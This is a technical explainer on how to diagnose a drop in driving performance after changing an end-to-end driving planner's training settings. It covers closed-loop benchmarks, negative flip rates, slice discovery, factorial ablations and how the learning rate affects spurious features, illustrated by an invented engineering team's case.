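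Ego status can therefore improve one kind of score and damage the other. *World knowledge-enhanced Reasoning Using Instruction-guided Interactor in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that giving ego status as text to a language-model planner substantially improved open-loop planning. *DriveMLP* (2026) tested planners in simulation on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Adding ego status lowered the score of an imitation-trained transformer from 61.25 to 54.76 and that of a simpler imitation-trained network from 54.90 to 53.64. When the team trained the simpler network by reinforcement learning, letting it drive in simulation and learn from the results, ego status raised its score from 78.79 to 90.38. Ego status is thus a useful input, and the damage seems to come from learning to use it on recordings alone, though the paper offers this explanation as a hypothesis that fits the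 scores.

A change to the training recipe could make a planner depend more on its own motion without raising its validation error. A quick way to check is to compute the error separately on frames where the expert's action changes. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024) used such a rule to thin out training data. It kept every frame in which the target speed changed by more than 0.1 m/s or the direction to a point on the planned path changed by more than 0.5 degrees, about 40% of the total. On validation data, the speed threshold would pick out many of the moments when a driver begins to brake.

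### What newer benchmarks can miss

Benchmark designers have responded to these problems. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based measures. The planner receives one recorded moment and returns a four-second trajectory, which the benchmark simulates among traffic that replays its recorded motion. The second version moves closer to closed-loop evaluation by adding a stage with synthetic views that depend on the planner's first trajectory, while Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop.

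The first version's score is

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. TTC is based on the time left before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compared published results for different planners. Among seven planners, the ranking by plain displacement error had a correlation of only −0.36 with the ranking by driving score on Bench2Drive (−1 would be perfect, because a low error is good). Among eight planners, the correlation with driving score was 0.90 for the NAVSIM score, 0.83 for the progress measure alone, and only 0.45 for the collision measure, partly because all eight scored at least 97.8 on collisions.

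Some rankings still reversed. SafeDrive, a cautious planner, had the best collision score but ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. The paper attributes this to slow driving, which does little harm over four seconds but can make the car miss a green light and eventually run out of time.

A correlation of 0.90 is good evidence that NAVSIM can separate strong planners from weak ones, but much weaker evidence that it can separate two versions of the same planner. The eight driving scores ranged from 46 to 89, and the paper puts the variation between seeds at about 5 points, which is more than many changes to the training recipe would produce. The paper also warns that the correlation within one architecture could be higher or lower.

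Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) give a more specific reason for caution in *Driving on Memory*. They replaced the camera input of a planner called DrivoR with stored features from earlier drives at the same place. These features could provide information about the road layout and typical traffic there, but not about the vehicles currently around the car. They also tested DrivoR with ego status as its only input.

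| Planner's input besides ego status | NAVSIM v1 score | Bench2Drive success | RealEngine, open loop | RealEngine, inserted road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current camera images | 93.7 | 30.5% | 86.6 | 53.8 |
| Memories of the place | 91.1 | 9.5% | 87.1 | 28.1 |
| Nothing | 72.9 | 2.4% | 65.6 | 39.2 |

Without seeing the traffic, the planner lost only 2.6 points on NAVSIM but more than two thirds of its successes on Bench2Drive. The contrast was similar in RealEngine, a photorealistic simulator, on scenes from NAVSIM. In open loop, the planner with memories matched the one with cameras. It fell far behind when the simulator inserted other road users, though that test had only 21 scenarios.

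In most of the cases Löwens and colleagues examined where the planner with memories stopped at crosswalks and red lights, the recorded car was already braking when the test began, and the planner only had to continue. This is the most useful detail for a team investigating late braking, because a planner that starts to brake too late could pass such a test. Bench2Drive scenarios begin with the car standing still, so the initial speed doesn't indicate whether the car will need to brake.

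### Replaying the same routes with both networks

A description of a behaviour change should start from closed-loop drives. The team should run both networks on the same routes, with the same weather, traffic settings and simulator version, and log speed, controls and the positions of other road users at every step. Even then, chance can change the outcome of a route. If both networks complete a route half the time, one run of each will show the old network succeeding and the new one failing a quarter of the time. When the outcome of a route differs between the networks, the team should therefore repeat that route several times with each.

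The drives stop being comparable once the cars separate, because the traffic reacts to each of them. The team can find the first clear difference in speed or position, take the images and motion history from just before that point in the old network's drive, and give them to both networks. If the new network plans to brake later than the old one on this identical input, its response to the scene has changed. If the plans agree, the cause may be an earlier difference that brought the car to the scene at another speed.

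Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, supply a way to count the changes. A negative flip is a case the old model handled correctly and the new model gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is

NFR = (number of negative flips) / (number of test cases)

Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the validation images. If half of those changes were for the worse, the negative flip rate (NFR), the share of images that the old model classified correctly and the new one did not, was 5.2%. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 produced an NFR of 3%, so higher accuracy does not guarantee that users see no new mistakes.

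A model with many errors has more opportunities for flips, so Yan and colleagues also define a relative rate:

relative NFR = NFR / [(1 − old error rate) × new error rate]

The relative rate divides the negative flip rate (NFR) by the rate we would expect if the two models made their mistakes independently. For two classifiers trained in the same way, with errors of 30.24% and 30.29%, the NFR was 6.44% and the relative rate was about 30%. The new model made less than a third as many new mistakes as we would expect if the mistakes were independent, because both models failed on many of the same difficult images.

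For driving, a successful route can count as a correct answer. The invented team's 20 negative flips on 220 routes give an NFR of 9.1% and a relative rate of about 45%. A new seed alone would be expected to change about 25 routes, which would give an NFR of 5.7% if half of the changes were negative. The next task is to find where the extra negative flips are.

Success is a coarse measure because a car that stops ten centimetres from an obstacle succeeds, while one that touches it fails. The team should also record how close each drive came to failing, for example by the smallest time to collision, because that margin can change even on routes where the outcome did not.

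### Grouping the failures

The first way to group changes in the driving is by infraction. When Klingner and colleagues increased the training data from about 100,000 to 228,000 images, the driving score rose from 16.8 to 32.2. Pedestrian collisions became about 70% less frequent, but the car got stuck roughly five times as often, though this figure varied widely between tests. An engineer who looked only at the driving score would have missed that the car was getting stuck more often.

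The second grouping is by properties of the scene, which requires routes that isolate those properties. Zimmerlin and colleagues split routes of 8 to 12 km, each containing around 100 scenarios, into short routes with one scenario each, which let them trace failures to specific situations. In one situation, the car moved into the oncoming lane to pass roadworks and failed to return once the traffic cones left the camera image. The laser scanner still detected the cones, which suggested that the network relied too heavily on the camera.

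Bench2Drive sorts its 220 routes into five groups: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs. The network that Zimmerlin and colleagues trained succeeded on 67% of all routes, compared with 33% for an earlier planner called DriveAdapter. On the giving-way routes, however, the network succeeded on only 40% and DriveAdapter on 50%. All the published rates for that group are multiples of ten, which suggests that the group has ten routes and that the two planners' results differ by one route.

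A slice is a subset of test cases that share a describable property, and it needs to be defined carefully. Zimmerlin and colleagues point out that frames with a target speed of zero include both long waits at red lights and short, critical stops for pedestrians. A slice called "braking" would consist mostly of waits at red lights. The slice "stationary vehicle ahead, car still moving" is more informative because it describes the situation the network has to respond to.

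In the invented case, that property separates the flips:

| Invented case | Routes | Old network succeeds | New network succeeds | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary lead vehicle | 40 | 34 | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| All other routes | 180 | 138 | 139 | 8 | 9 |

The slice contains 18% of the routes and 60% of the negative flips. The success rate within the slice falls from 85% to 60%, but it does not fall on the other routes.

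If nobody has guessed the property, a program can search for it. The team labels every route with facts from the simulator, such as the approach speed, the lighting, the curvature of the road and the state of the vehicle ahead. A decision tree then splits the routes on whichever property best separates negative flips from the other routes, and splits the resulting groups again. The search should use flips instead of the new network's failures, because a slice that was always difficult contains many failures but few flips. Where labels are missing, the program can group scenes that produce similar activations in the network. Someone then has to guess what the scenes in each group share and test that guess.

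### Guarding against false finds

The more slices a program searches, the more of them will look bad by chance. Twenty yes-or-no properties define 40 slices with one condition and 760 with two. If the networks were equally good everywhere, a threshold of p < 0.05 could flag up to 40 of these 800 slices on average. In very small slices, the threshold can miss a real change. Bench2Drive has five routes for each of its 44 scenario types, and even if all five flipped from success to failure, the paired test from the previous section would give a p of 0.06.

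That test gives p = 0.013 for the 12 negative and 2 positive flips on the invented slice. This would be fairly strong evidence if the team had chosen the slice in advance. If it was the most extreme of 44 independent slices, a result at least this extreme could occur by chance up to 44% of the time. The testers' complaint about late braking doesn't resolve this either if it came from watching the same drives.

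The team can estimate the effect of the search by repeating it on scrambled results. The program assigns the success on each of the 31 changed routes to one of the two networks by coin toss, then searches all the slices again. After a thousand repetitions, the share of searches whose best slice has a p-value of 0.013 or lower is a p-value that accounts for the search. This works even when the slices overlap, but the result applies only to these two trained networks.

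The team should confirm the result on data that played no part in the search. Networks trained with other seeds can show whether the loss on these 40 routes comes from the training recipe rather than from a particular seed. New scenarios with stationary vehicles can show whether the loss extends beyond these routes. The team should settle the definition of the slice, the measurement and the number of drives before looking at any of the new results.

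The predicted effect should also be smaller than the one in the first pair of networks, because a search favours subsets of routes where chance has exaggerated the difference. The two recipes differ by 3.6 points on average, or about eight routes out of 220. If the whole loss falls on the 40 routes with a stationary vehicle, success there should drop by about 20 points, compared with 25 in the first pair.

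### Writing a stress test for late braking

Once the slice is defined, the team can build scenarios for it instead of waiting for them to occur on a route. Kieto proposes a stress test that is a useful model, though it covers recovery after leaving the lane and has not been run yet. The car starts 1, 2 or 3 m to either side of the lane centre, with its heading off by 0, 15 or 30 degrees in either direction, which gives 30 starting positions. It passes if, within five seconds and without a collision, it gets to less than 0.5 m from the centre and less than 5 degrees from the lane's direction, and stays there for one second. The result is a map of where recovery fails, which is more informative for an engineer than a single pass rate.

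A test for late braking can follow the same plan:

1. Place a stationary vehicle in the lane and vary the approach speed and the distance at which it becomes visible.
2. Let the car approach at a constant speed, so that its motion history contains no hint of braking.
3. Run the same scenes with the vehicle moving at the speed of traffic, and again with an empty road.
4. Record the distance and speed when braking begins, the deceleration the car then needs, and whether it stops in time.
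5. Drive every scene several times with each of the ten networks.

The comparison scenes in the third step narrow down the explanation. If the new networks also brake late behind slowing traffic, the slice is too narrow. If they drive faster on the empty road, they may be responding to the obstacle as promptly as before but reaching it at a higher speed. The scenes must also be solvable. Zimmerlin and colleagues report that PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal state, succeeds on 92% of Bench2Drive routes. Such a driver can reveal scenes in which no car could have stopped.

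Suppose that, on average over the scenes, all five networks from the new recipe start braking later than all five from the old one. The probability of a complete separation in either direction by chance is 2/252, or about 0.8%. In the invented case, the late braking reappears on the fresh scenes across seeds, but only when the vehicle ahead is stationary. The team can now measure this specific behaviour each time it changes only the learning rate or only the batch size.

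## Finding which training setting is responsible

In the invented case, the team deliberately changed two settings, the learning rate and the batch size, but other things may have changed with them. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes the same problem in ordinary software. A new release of the debugger GDB no longer passed on the arguments Zeller entered in his graphical front end, and 178,000 lines had changed since the release that worked. His search program traced the failure to a single change within a few hours by testing versions that contained only some of the changes. An engineer can search training settings in the same way, but each test requires training several networks. The team should therefore start by ruling out causes whose effects could be mistaken for those of the settings.

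### What can look like an effect of the settings

The most useful check is to retrain the old recipe with the current code, data, libraries and hardware. If the old behaviour returns, none of these explains the change on its own. The invented team has already done this, and the five networks it retrained with the old recipe averaged 77.6%, close to the 78.2% of the network in use.

If the old behaviour does not return, the data pipeline is a good place to look. In their 2021 lecture on troubleshooting deep networks, *Lecture 7*, Tobin, Le and Rachakonda explain that bugs, hyperparameters and faulty datasets can all cause the same drop in performance, and that most deep learning bugs are invisible. *BugDoc* (2020) mentions a pipeline whose forecasts went wrong after the resolution of its input data changed. The team can run one recorded drive through both versions of its pipeline and compare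 the numbers that reach the network.

Libraries and hardware can change even when the training settings stay the same. According to *Mojo* (2026), libraries such as cuDNN choose between several implementations of the same operation, partly based on batch size, and an upgrade can silently change the choice. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that networks trained on different types of graphics card can have similar accuracy but very different predictions, even with deterministic operations switched on. These changes affect rounding, which acts much like a new seed, so they are unlikely to explain a drop in the average over five seeds.

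Changing the batch size also changes the effect of every setting measured in steps. Kieto's planner trained for 53 epochs on 165,777 five-frame windows in batches of 409, or about 405 steps per epoch. Suppose its schedule had included a warm-up of 1,000 steps and a cut in the learning rate after 10,000. The warm-up would have lasted two and a half epochs, and the cut would have come in epoch 25. With batches four times as large, each epoch would have only about 101 steps, so the warm-up would last almost ten epochs, and the 53 epochs would end after about 5,400 steps, before the cut.

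Defining the schedule as fractions of the whole run avoids this, but the network still gets a quarter as many updates. The team can also train the new recipe for four times as many epochs to separate the effect of the number of updates from that of the batch size.

Weight decay can change in a similar way. In plain gradient descent and in the usual version of the optimiser AdamW, each update shrinks every weight by a factor of 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay setting. Over S steps, decay alone would therefore multiply a weight by about

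e^(−ηλS)

The invented new recipe has a third of the old η and a quarter of the old S, so with the same λ the exponent is a twelfth as large. If the old recipe used a λ of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, decay alone would shrink a weight to 5% of its starting value under the old recipe, but only to 78% under the new one. If the late braking disappears when the team multiplies λ by twelve, the changes to η and S probably caused it by weakening the decay.

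If each run ends when its validation error stops improving, a new learning rate can also change how long the network trains, so the team should compare the recipes at several points in training.

### Why the same seed can give different initial weights

A seed determines a stream of random numbers, and the training program takes numbers from it in order. Wagner, in a blog post on the interpretability of hyperparameters, points out that changing how many numbers one component needs also changes the initial weights of the components initialized after it. For example, if widening the first layer increases the numbers it uses from 1,000 to 1,200, the second layer starts with number 1,201 instead of 1,001 and gets different weights, although its own settings are the same. Wagner's remedy is to give each component its own random number generator, seeded from the main seed and the component's name.

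In the hypothetical example, the network's architecture stays the same, so the same seed should give the same initial weights. But increasing the batch size changes how the images are grouped and can change which random augmentation each image gets.

An extra measurement during training can change the random numbers used afterwards if it draws from the same generator. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) describes a framework that copies the model, the optimiser and the generator's state before each measurement and restores them afterwards. Copying the generator's state may not be enough when the library changes, because *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) found that two implementations of the same algorithm can produce different numbers from an identical state. The safest way to start two runs from the same weights is to save the weights in a file and load it for both.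 The team still needs several seeds per recipe, since training amplifies any later difference between the runs.

### Testing the settings separately and together

The invented team now trains five networks for each of the two combinations it has not tried, then tests all 20 networks on the 40 routes with a stationary vehicle ahead. The table gives the average success rates.

| Invented case | Batch size 256 | Batch size 1,024 |
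|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 3e-4 | 85% | 80% |
| Learning rate 1e-4 | 78% | 60% |

The larger batch alone costs 5 points, and the lower learning rate alone costs 7. If the two effects simply added up, both changes together would cost 12 points and leave 73%. The actual figure is 60%, and the difference is the interaction:

60 − 80 − 78 + 85 = −13 points

Neither setting alone is the cause, because more than half of the 25-point loss appears only when both change. (A loss of 25 points on these 40 routes lowers overall success by 4.5 points, so the new networks must do about one point better on the other routes to give the overall drop of 3.6.)

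If the team tested one change at a time, its conclusion would depend on which recipe it started from. Each change looks minor when added to the old recipe. But restoring the old batch size in the new recipe recovers 18 points, and restoring the old learning rate instead recovers 20, so either setting looks like the main cause.

Box (1989), in *Do Interactions Matter?*, argues that engineers miss important effects when they vary one factor at a time. His example is an experiment at the bearing manufacturer SKF, which tested every combination of three design changes and found an interaction that manufacturers had missed for decades. The cage design made little difference. Averaged over the two cages, the relative lifetime was 18 with neither of the other changes, 21 with a new heat treatment alone, 23 with a different osculation (how closely the ring's groove fits the balls) alone, and 106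 with both.

Box was answering a claim that interactions are unimportant or vanish when the results are put on another scale. The size of the interaction in the invented case depends somewhat on the scale. On the log-odds scale, which statisticians often use for success rates, independent effects would predict 71% instead of 73%, but the observed 60% is still well below that.

An interaction is also harder to measure precisely than the difference between two recipes. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and each combination has five networks, the standard error is about 0.9σ for the interaction and 0.6σ for the difference. The 13-point interaction is statistically significant at the 0.05 level only if σ is below about 6.9 points, or just under three of the 40 routes. The team can estimate σ from its 20 networks before drawing a conclusion.

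*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between two recipes among the settings by evaluating every combination of the changes. Each setting's share, called its Shapley value, is its average effect over all the orders in which an engineer could make the changes. The larger batch lowers the score by 5 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, so its share is 11.5 points. The learning rate's share is the average of 7 and 20, or 13.5. The shares add up to the total drop of 25 points but don't show the interaction between the settings, so the team should report that as well.

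For one transformer trained on text, most of the improvement from tuning came from the learning rate, but tuning the optimiser's momentum instead could have achieved a similar one. An engineer may therefore be able to fix a problem by changing a different setting from the one that caused it.

### Searching a longer list of changes

With two changed settings, reverting each one separately completes the table of combinations. With three or more, the designs differ. *Facilitating Database Tuning with Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2021) describes an ablation path, which tries every remaining change at each stage, keeps the best one and repeats. To explain a drop in performance, the team would keep the most harmful change instead. The next table lists how many additional networks each design must train, assuming five seeds per recipe and finished results for the old and new recipes.

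| Settings changed | Revert one at a time | Ablation path | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 30 |
| 6 | 30 | 100 | 310 |

A factorial design, which tests all combinations of settings, needs less training than the last column suggests, because every network helps to estimate the effect of every setting. With three settings and only three networks for each of the eight combinations, the average effect of each setting can be estimated by comparing 12 networks with the other 12. A fractional design needs fewer networks because it uses only a chosen subset of the combinations, but some interactions can then be indistinguishable from the effects of single settings. Wever and colleagues found that interactions among at most three settings explained most of the variation in validation performance in their benchmarks, but the behaviour of a slice may be less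 simple.

Bisection takes fewer tests when one change is responsible. It splits the list of changes in half, tests each half and continues with the half that fails. In Zeller's worked example with eight changes, this takes five tests. If both halves pass but the full set fails, the failure depends on changes from both halves. The algorithm then searches one half while keeping the other half's changes applied. With eight changes, it takes seven tests to find a responsible pair and 14 if all eight changes are required to cause the failure.

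But bisection requires marking every recipe as a pass or a fail, and in the invented case the mark depends on the threshold. If the team counts a success rate below 70% as a failure, each change passes alone and the search correctly returns both. With a threshold of 79%, the learning rate alone fails, so the search returns only the learning rate. At 82%, it returns whichever setting it tests first.

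Run-to-run variation makes those verdicts unreliable as well. *Git Bayesect* (hauntsaninja, 2026) describes a tool for such cases that keeps a probability for each change in a code history and updates the probabilities after every test. Suppose four changes are equally suspect, and a test fails 20% of the time before the bad change and 80% of the time after it. One failure on the second-oldest version raises the probability that the bad change was already present from 50% to 80%. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, a study of more than 13,000 test breakages at Google, found that a similar method located faulty changes more accurately than ordinary bisection.

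The tool relies on behaviour changing at a single point in the history, so its result can mislead when settings interact. If the invented team had enlarged the batch on Monday and lowered the learning rate on Wednesday, the success rate would have fallen from 85% to 80% and then to 60%. The search would probably return Wednesday's change, although undoing Monday's would recover almost as much.

Training may fail with some combinations of settings, for example because the loss diverges. Zeller treats such tests as unresolved and tries smaller groups of changes. He also recommends keeping related changes in the same group, which could mean changing the learning rate and its warm-up together.

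### Comparing settings fairly

The experiment with four combinations explains why this particular new recipe does worse. It does not show that a batch size of 1,024 always causes late braking, because another learning rate might suit the larger batch better. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning, classifies hyperparameters by their role in an experiment:

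- Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect the team wants to measure.
- Nuisance hyperparameters are those the team must retune for each value of the scientific ones to make the comparison fair.
- Fixed hyperparameters keep the same value throughout, so the conclusions may not hold for other values.

To test whether large batches cause late braking, the invented team would treat batch size as the scientific hyperparameter and learning rate as a nuisance hyperparameter. It could try four learning rates with each of the two batch sizes, then compare the best network from each. If a learning rate of 6e-4 brought the larger batch back to 85%, the larger batch would be harmless with a suitable learning rate. With one seed per trial, the search requires training eight networks. Retraining the best two settings with five new seeds each adds ten more.

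The team should choose the winning trial by closed-loop success, measured on routes not used in the final comparison. Google's guide usually ranks trials by validation error, but in the invented case validation error favours the recipe that drives worse. The guide also warns that a small learning rate can reduce overfitting only because it makes training less effective. Both batch sizes should get the same number of trials, so that neither benefits more from luck. The guide cautions that retuning many nuisance hyperparameters raises the risk of tuning each too little, which could make a good batch size look bad.

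### Reading the training logs

The comparisons so far use finished networks. Training logs can show when a problem arose, and sometimes they show problems that are not visible in the final score. For example, in Kieto's September 2026 CARLA study, the network trained with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 3e-3, and the program measured validation loss every 50 steps. Shortly after epoch 10, the loss rose to 0.057, 37 times its average for epoch 10. The F1 score for turns, which combines the share of predicted turns that are real with the share of real turns the network predicts, fell from 0.78 to zero. The loss returned to its earlier level at about epoch 20, and the F1 score at about epoch 22. By the end of training, both were better than before the spike.

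Kieto released the network from epoch 10, just before the spike. A run with the same settings that stopped a little later could have produced a network that misses turns.

Kieto did not investigate the cause or retrain with other seeds. The learning rate is a plausible cause, since it is 30 times the rate used for SMTS and SparseDriveV2, but those are different networks. An engineer could test this by restarting training several times from epoch 10 with the optimiser's saved state, keeping the settings in some runs, lowering the learning rate in others, and changing the order of the data in the rest. If the spike returns in every order but disappears at the lower rate, the higher rate is necessary for the spike, though it may not be the only cause. If the spike returns only with the original order, particular batches are more likely to be involved. Kieto's program saved a checkpoint only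 every ten epochs, so none of the saved networks come from the worst of the spike. More frequent checkpoints would let an engineer test how the network drives at that point.

The gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient vector, can help to explain a spike. A jump in a single step suggests an unusual batch, while a gradual rise suggests that training is becoming unstable. The invented team cannot compare the raw values between its two recipes, however, because on average

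(logged norm)² = (norm over all the data)² + V/B

where V is the total variance of the gradient between single examples and B is the batch size. Quadrupling the batch size lowers the logged norm even if the network is the same.

The log should also include the error on each slice of the data. Between epoch 10 and the last epochs of Kieto's run, the error on straight driving fell from 0.00084 to 0.00036, but the error on left turns fell only from 0.00098 to 0.00093.

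The team in the example should therefore score its saved checkpoints on the routes with a stationary vehicle. If the new networks learn to brake in time and later lose the ability, the team can check what the schedule did when they lost it. If they never learn it, the cause probably lies earlier. The team should compare the recipes both at equal epochs and at equal step counts. Since a run can end on what Google calls a lucky or unlucky step, the average of several neighbouring checkpoints is more reliable than the last one.

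### Switching a setting partway through

A difference can appear in the slice scores long after the setting caused it. To find out when the setting acts, the team can train with the old recipe up to a chosen point, switch to the new settings and finish training. The switch changes the recipe for the rest of the run, whereas the spawn-and-perturb experiments disturb the weights once.

Suppose that switching to the new settings after 10% of training causes nearly the full 25-point drop, while switching halfway through causes almost none. The new settings would then be causing the drop early in training, and adjusting only the end of the schedule would not help. Switching from the new settings back to the old ones tests whether the damage is permanent. If the networks recover, a final phase with the old settings might fix the problem.

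Switching a setting mid-run can have side effects. Suddenly tripling the learning rate, for example, may cause a loss spike, so the team should raise it gradually. The team should also stop and restart some runs without changing any setting, to check that restarting has no effect. Continuing from a halfway checkpoint takes only half the compute of a full run, but all continuations from one checkpoint share the chance features of that network, so the team needs checkpoints from several seeds.

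### Cheaper tests and their risks

Before training anything new, the team can look at networks left over from its earlier tuning. *BugDoc* searches the records of past runs for settings that explain a failure and adds new runs where the records are not enough. The number of runs it needs often grows only linearly with the number of settings. Testing the old networks on the slice routes can show which settings deserve a proper comparison, though many of these networks will have only one seed and differ in several settings at once.

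A team can also train for fewer epochs, use a smaller network, or measure the error on recorded frames from just before braking instead of simulating driving. It can also use a surrogate, a model that predicts a recipe's score from those of earlier recipes. Wever and colleagues suggest this for analyses that would otherwise need too many training runs.

Short runs are particularly risky in the invented case. A lower learning rate and fewer updates both slow training, so after a tenth of the epochs the new recipe might look worse only because it has made less progress. Full training could remove that difference, or produce an interaction that was absent from the short runs.

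The team should first try any low-compute test on the old and new recipes, where the team already knows the result. If the test doesn't reproduce the gap between 85% and 60%, it won't be useful for the combinations in between. Even if it does, it can still give a wrong estimate of how much each setting contributes to the drop, so the team should check at least one intermediate combination with full training and closed-loop driving.

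## How training settings change what a network learns

In the invented case, most of the harm comes from combining the larger batch with the lower learning rate, but the success rates don't show what the new networks learned differently. A network could recognise a stopped car by its lit brake lights, by how quickly the gap to it closes, or by the cars standing still beside it. On most recorded drives these cues agree, so relying on any one of them gives nearly the same loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result by Allen-Zhu and Li that when any one of several features is enough to classify most examples, a single network tends to learn only one of them, and networks trained independently learn different ones. The training settings can influence which feature a network uses.

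### Learning rate and spurious features

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on data with a known spurious feature. In Colored MNIST, for example, the colour of a handwritten digit matches its class in 97.5% of the training images. Colour is uninformative in the test images, so a network has to use the digit's shape, the core feature, to classify them correctly.

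The team used fully connected and convolutional networks, three sizes of ResNet, and a Swin Transformer. Most networks trained at a constant learning rate until they classified every training image correctly. The table gives the lowest and highest average test accuracy across the learning rates for some of the combinations.

| Data | Core feature | Spurious feature | Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
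| Colored MNIST | Digit shape | Digit colour | ResNet18 | 68.3–91.5% |
| Double MNIST | Left digit | Brighter right digit | ResNet50 | 42.0–95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Object in a photo | Digit beside it | ResNet18 | 26.2–47.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Object in a photo | Digit beside it | Fully connected | 35.2–35.4% |
| CelebA (faces) | Gender | Hair colour | Swin Transformer | 40.9–48.2% (worst group) |

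Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. The fully connected network's accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR hardly changed, but that network was tested over only a tenfold range of learning rates, compared with a 250-fold range for ResNet18. The hypothetical team lowered its learning rate only threefold, so the table does not show how large an effect the team should expect.

The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are ordinary photo collections with no planted spurious feature. Networks trained at high learning rates relied more on the outlines of objects, and less on backgrounds, colours and textures, than those trained at low rates. This evidence comes from attribution maps, which score each pixel by its estimated influence and have limits that a later section covers.

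Barsbey and colleagues then varied other settings of a ResNet18 one at a time. The next table shows the best accuracy each setting reached.

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 46.2% | 96.6% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 46.4% | 95.7% |
| L1 penalty on weights | 90.3% | 46.1% | 95.9% |
| L2 penalty on weights | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% |
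| Focal loss | 91.8% | 40.4% | 95.9% |
| ASAM (seeks flat minima) | 91.0% | 34.1% | 95.8% |

The learning rate ranked first on two datasets and third on the other, usually by small margins. The researchers also favour high learning rates because networks trained with them kept more of their accuracy when neurons were removed. Combining a high learning rate with an L2 penalty did better than either alone, reaching 94.25% on Colored MNIST. Several settings can strengthen or weaken the same spurious feature, so a team that finds one should not assume that the learning rate is responsible.

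Much of the effect arises early in training. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the team started a ResNet18 at a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.001 by a chosen step. A high rate for the first 1,000 steps, about two passes through the data, gave almost the full benefit. If driving networks behave the same way, switching the invented recipe halfway through training should be too late to matter.

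### How confident errors can weaken a spurious feature

Barsbey and colleagues propose the following mechanism:

1. The network learns the simple spurious feature first. It is right on examples that agree with the feature and wrong on those that contradict it.
2. A high learning rate makes the weights grow quickly, and with them the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. The network becomes more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones.
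3. Cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, is very large for a confident error and almost zero for a confident correct answer. The contradicting examples therefore come to dominate the loss.
4. The resulting large updates disrupt the parts of the network that use the spurious feature.

At a low rate, this pressure is weaker, so the network can keep the spurious feature and memorise the exceptions one by one, which also leads to perfect training accuracy.

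A calculation with two classes shows how quickly the balance shifts. Suppose the network relies entirely on the spurious feature, and let k be the gap between its two logits. The loss is log(1 + e^k) on an example that contradicts the feature and log(1 + e^−k) on one that agrees with it. If 10% of the examples contradict the feature, their share of the total loss is

0.1 × log(1 + e^k) / [0.1 × log(1 + e^k) + 0.9 × log(1 + e^−k)]

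| Logit scale k | Loss if contradicting | Loss if agreeing | Contradicting share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.313 | 0.313 | 32% |
| 3 | 3.049 | 0.049 | 87% |
| 5 | 5.007 | 0.007 | 99% |

The same model shows why step size could matter. If the network could change only k, its loss would be lowest where e^k = 0.9/0.1, or k ≈ 2.2. With small steps, k would settle there, because the pushes from the two kinds of example balance. A large step can overshoot to k = 5, where the contradicting examples exert about 94% of the total push. Real networks can change much more than k, so this only illustrates the proposal.

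The supporting evidence is a correlation. Across learning rates, test accuracy was highest in the networks where contradicting examples reached the largest share of the loss during training. A stronger test would be to train at a high learning rate while keeping the logits small, and see whether the accuracy benefit disappears.

Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain how the updates, the shape of the loss and the learned features are connected. They also leave open what happens when there are several spurious features at once. A driving network could have at least two: brake lights and the car's own falling speed.

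The mechanism may also depend on the type of loss. Larger logits increase the cross-entropy loss for the same wrong answer, whereas squared error depends on the distance between the predicted trajectory and the right one, with no separate confidence to increase it. The mechanism may therefore fit planners that choose from a fixed list of trajectories better than those that output a path directly.

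### When a large learning rate hurts

Learning rates can have the opposite effect when a network starts from pretrained weights. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter language models, each at a range of learning rates. Among versions that had reached the same training loss, those trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability unrelated to the fine-tuning data, and their internal activations had rotated further from those of the original model.

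Their explanation compares how much an update lowers the loss with how much it rotates the activations. A longer step lowers the loss less per unit of length, but the rotation grows roughly in proportion to the length, so longer steps cause more rotation for the same fall in loss. Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 1 unit and rotates the activations by 1 degree, while a step twice as long lowers it by 1.6 units and rotates them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 8 units then takes eight short steps, which rotate the activations by 8 degrees in total, or five long steps, which rotate them by 10 degrees.

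Many driving networks also begin with a pretrained image network. Some, such as SMTS, keep that network's weights fixed, which prevents this kind of forgetting in it. If a team continues to train the image network, a high learning rate could overwrite features rarely needed for the driving data, such as those for unusual vehicles. But high rates can also help a pretrained network, as they did the Swin Transformer on CelebA. Rofin and colleagues tested abilities the model had before fine-tuning, while Barsbey and colleagues tested the trained task with a misleading cue removed. So a high learning rate could make a network lose some old features and still help it drop a spurious one.

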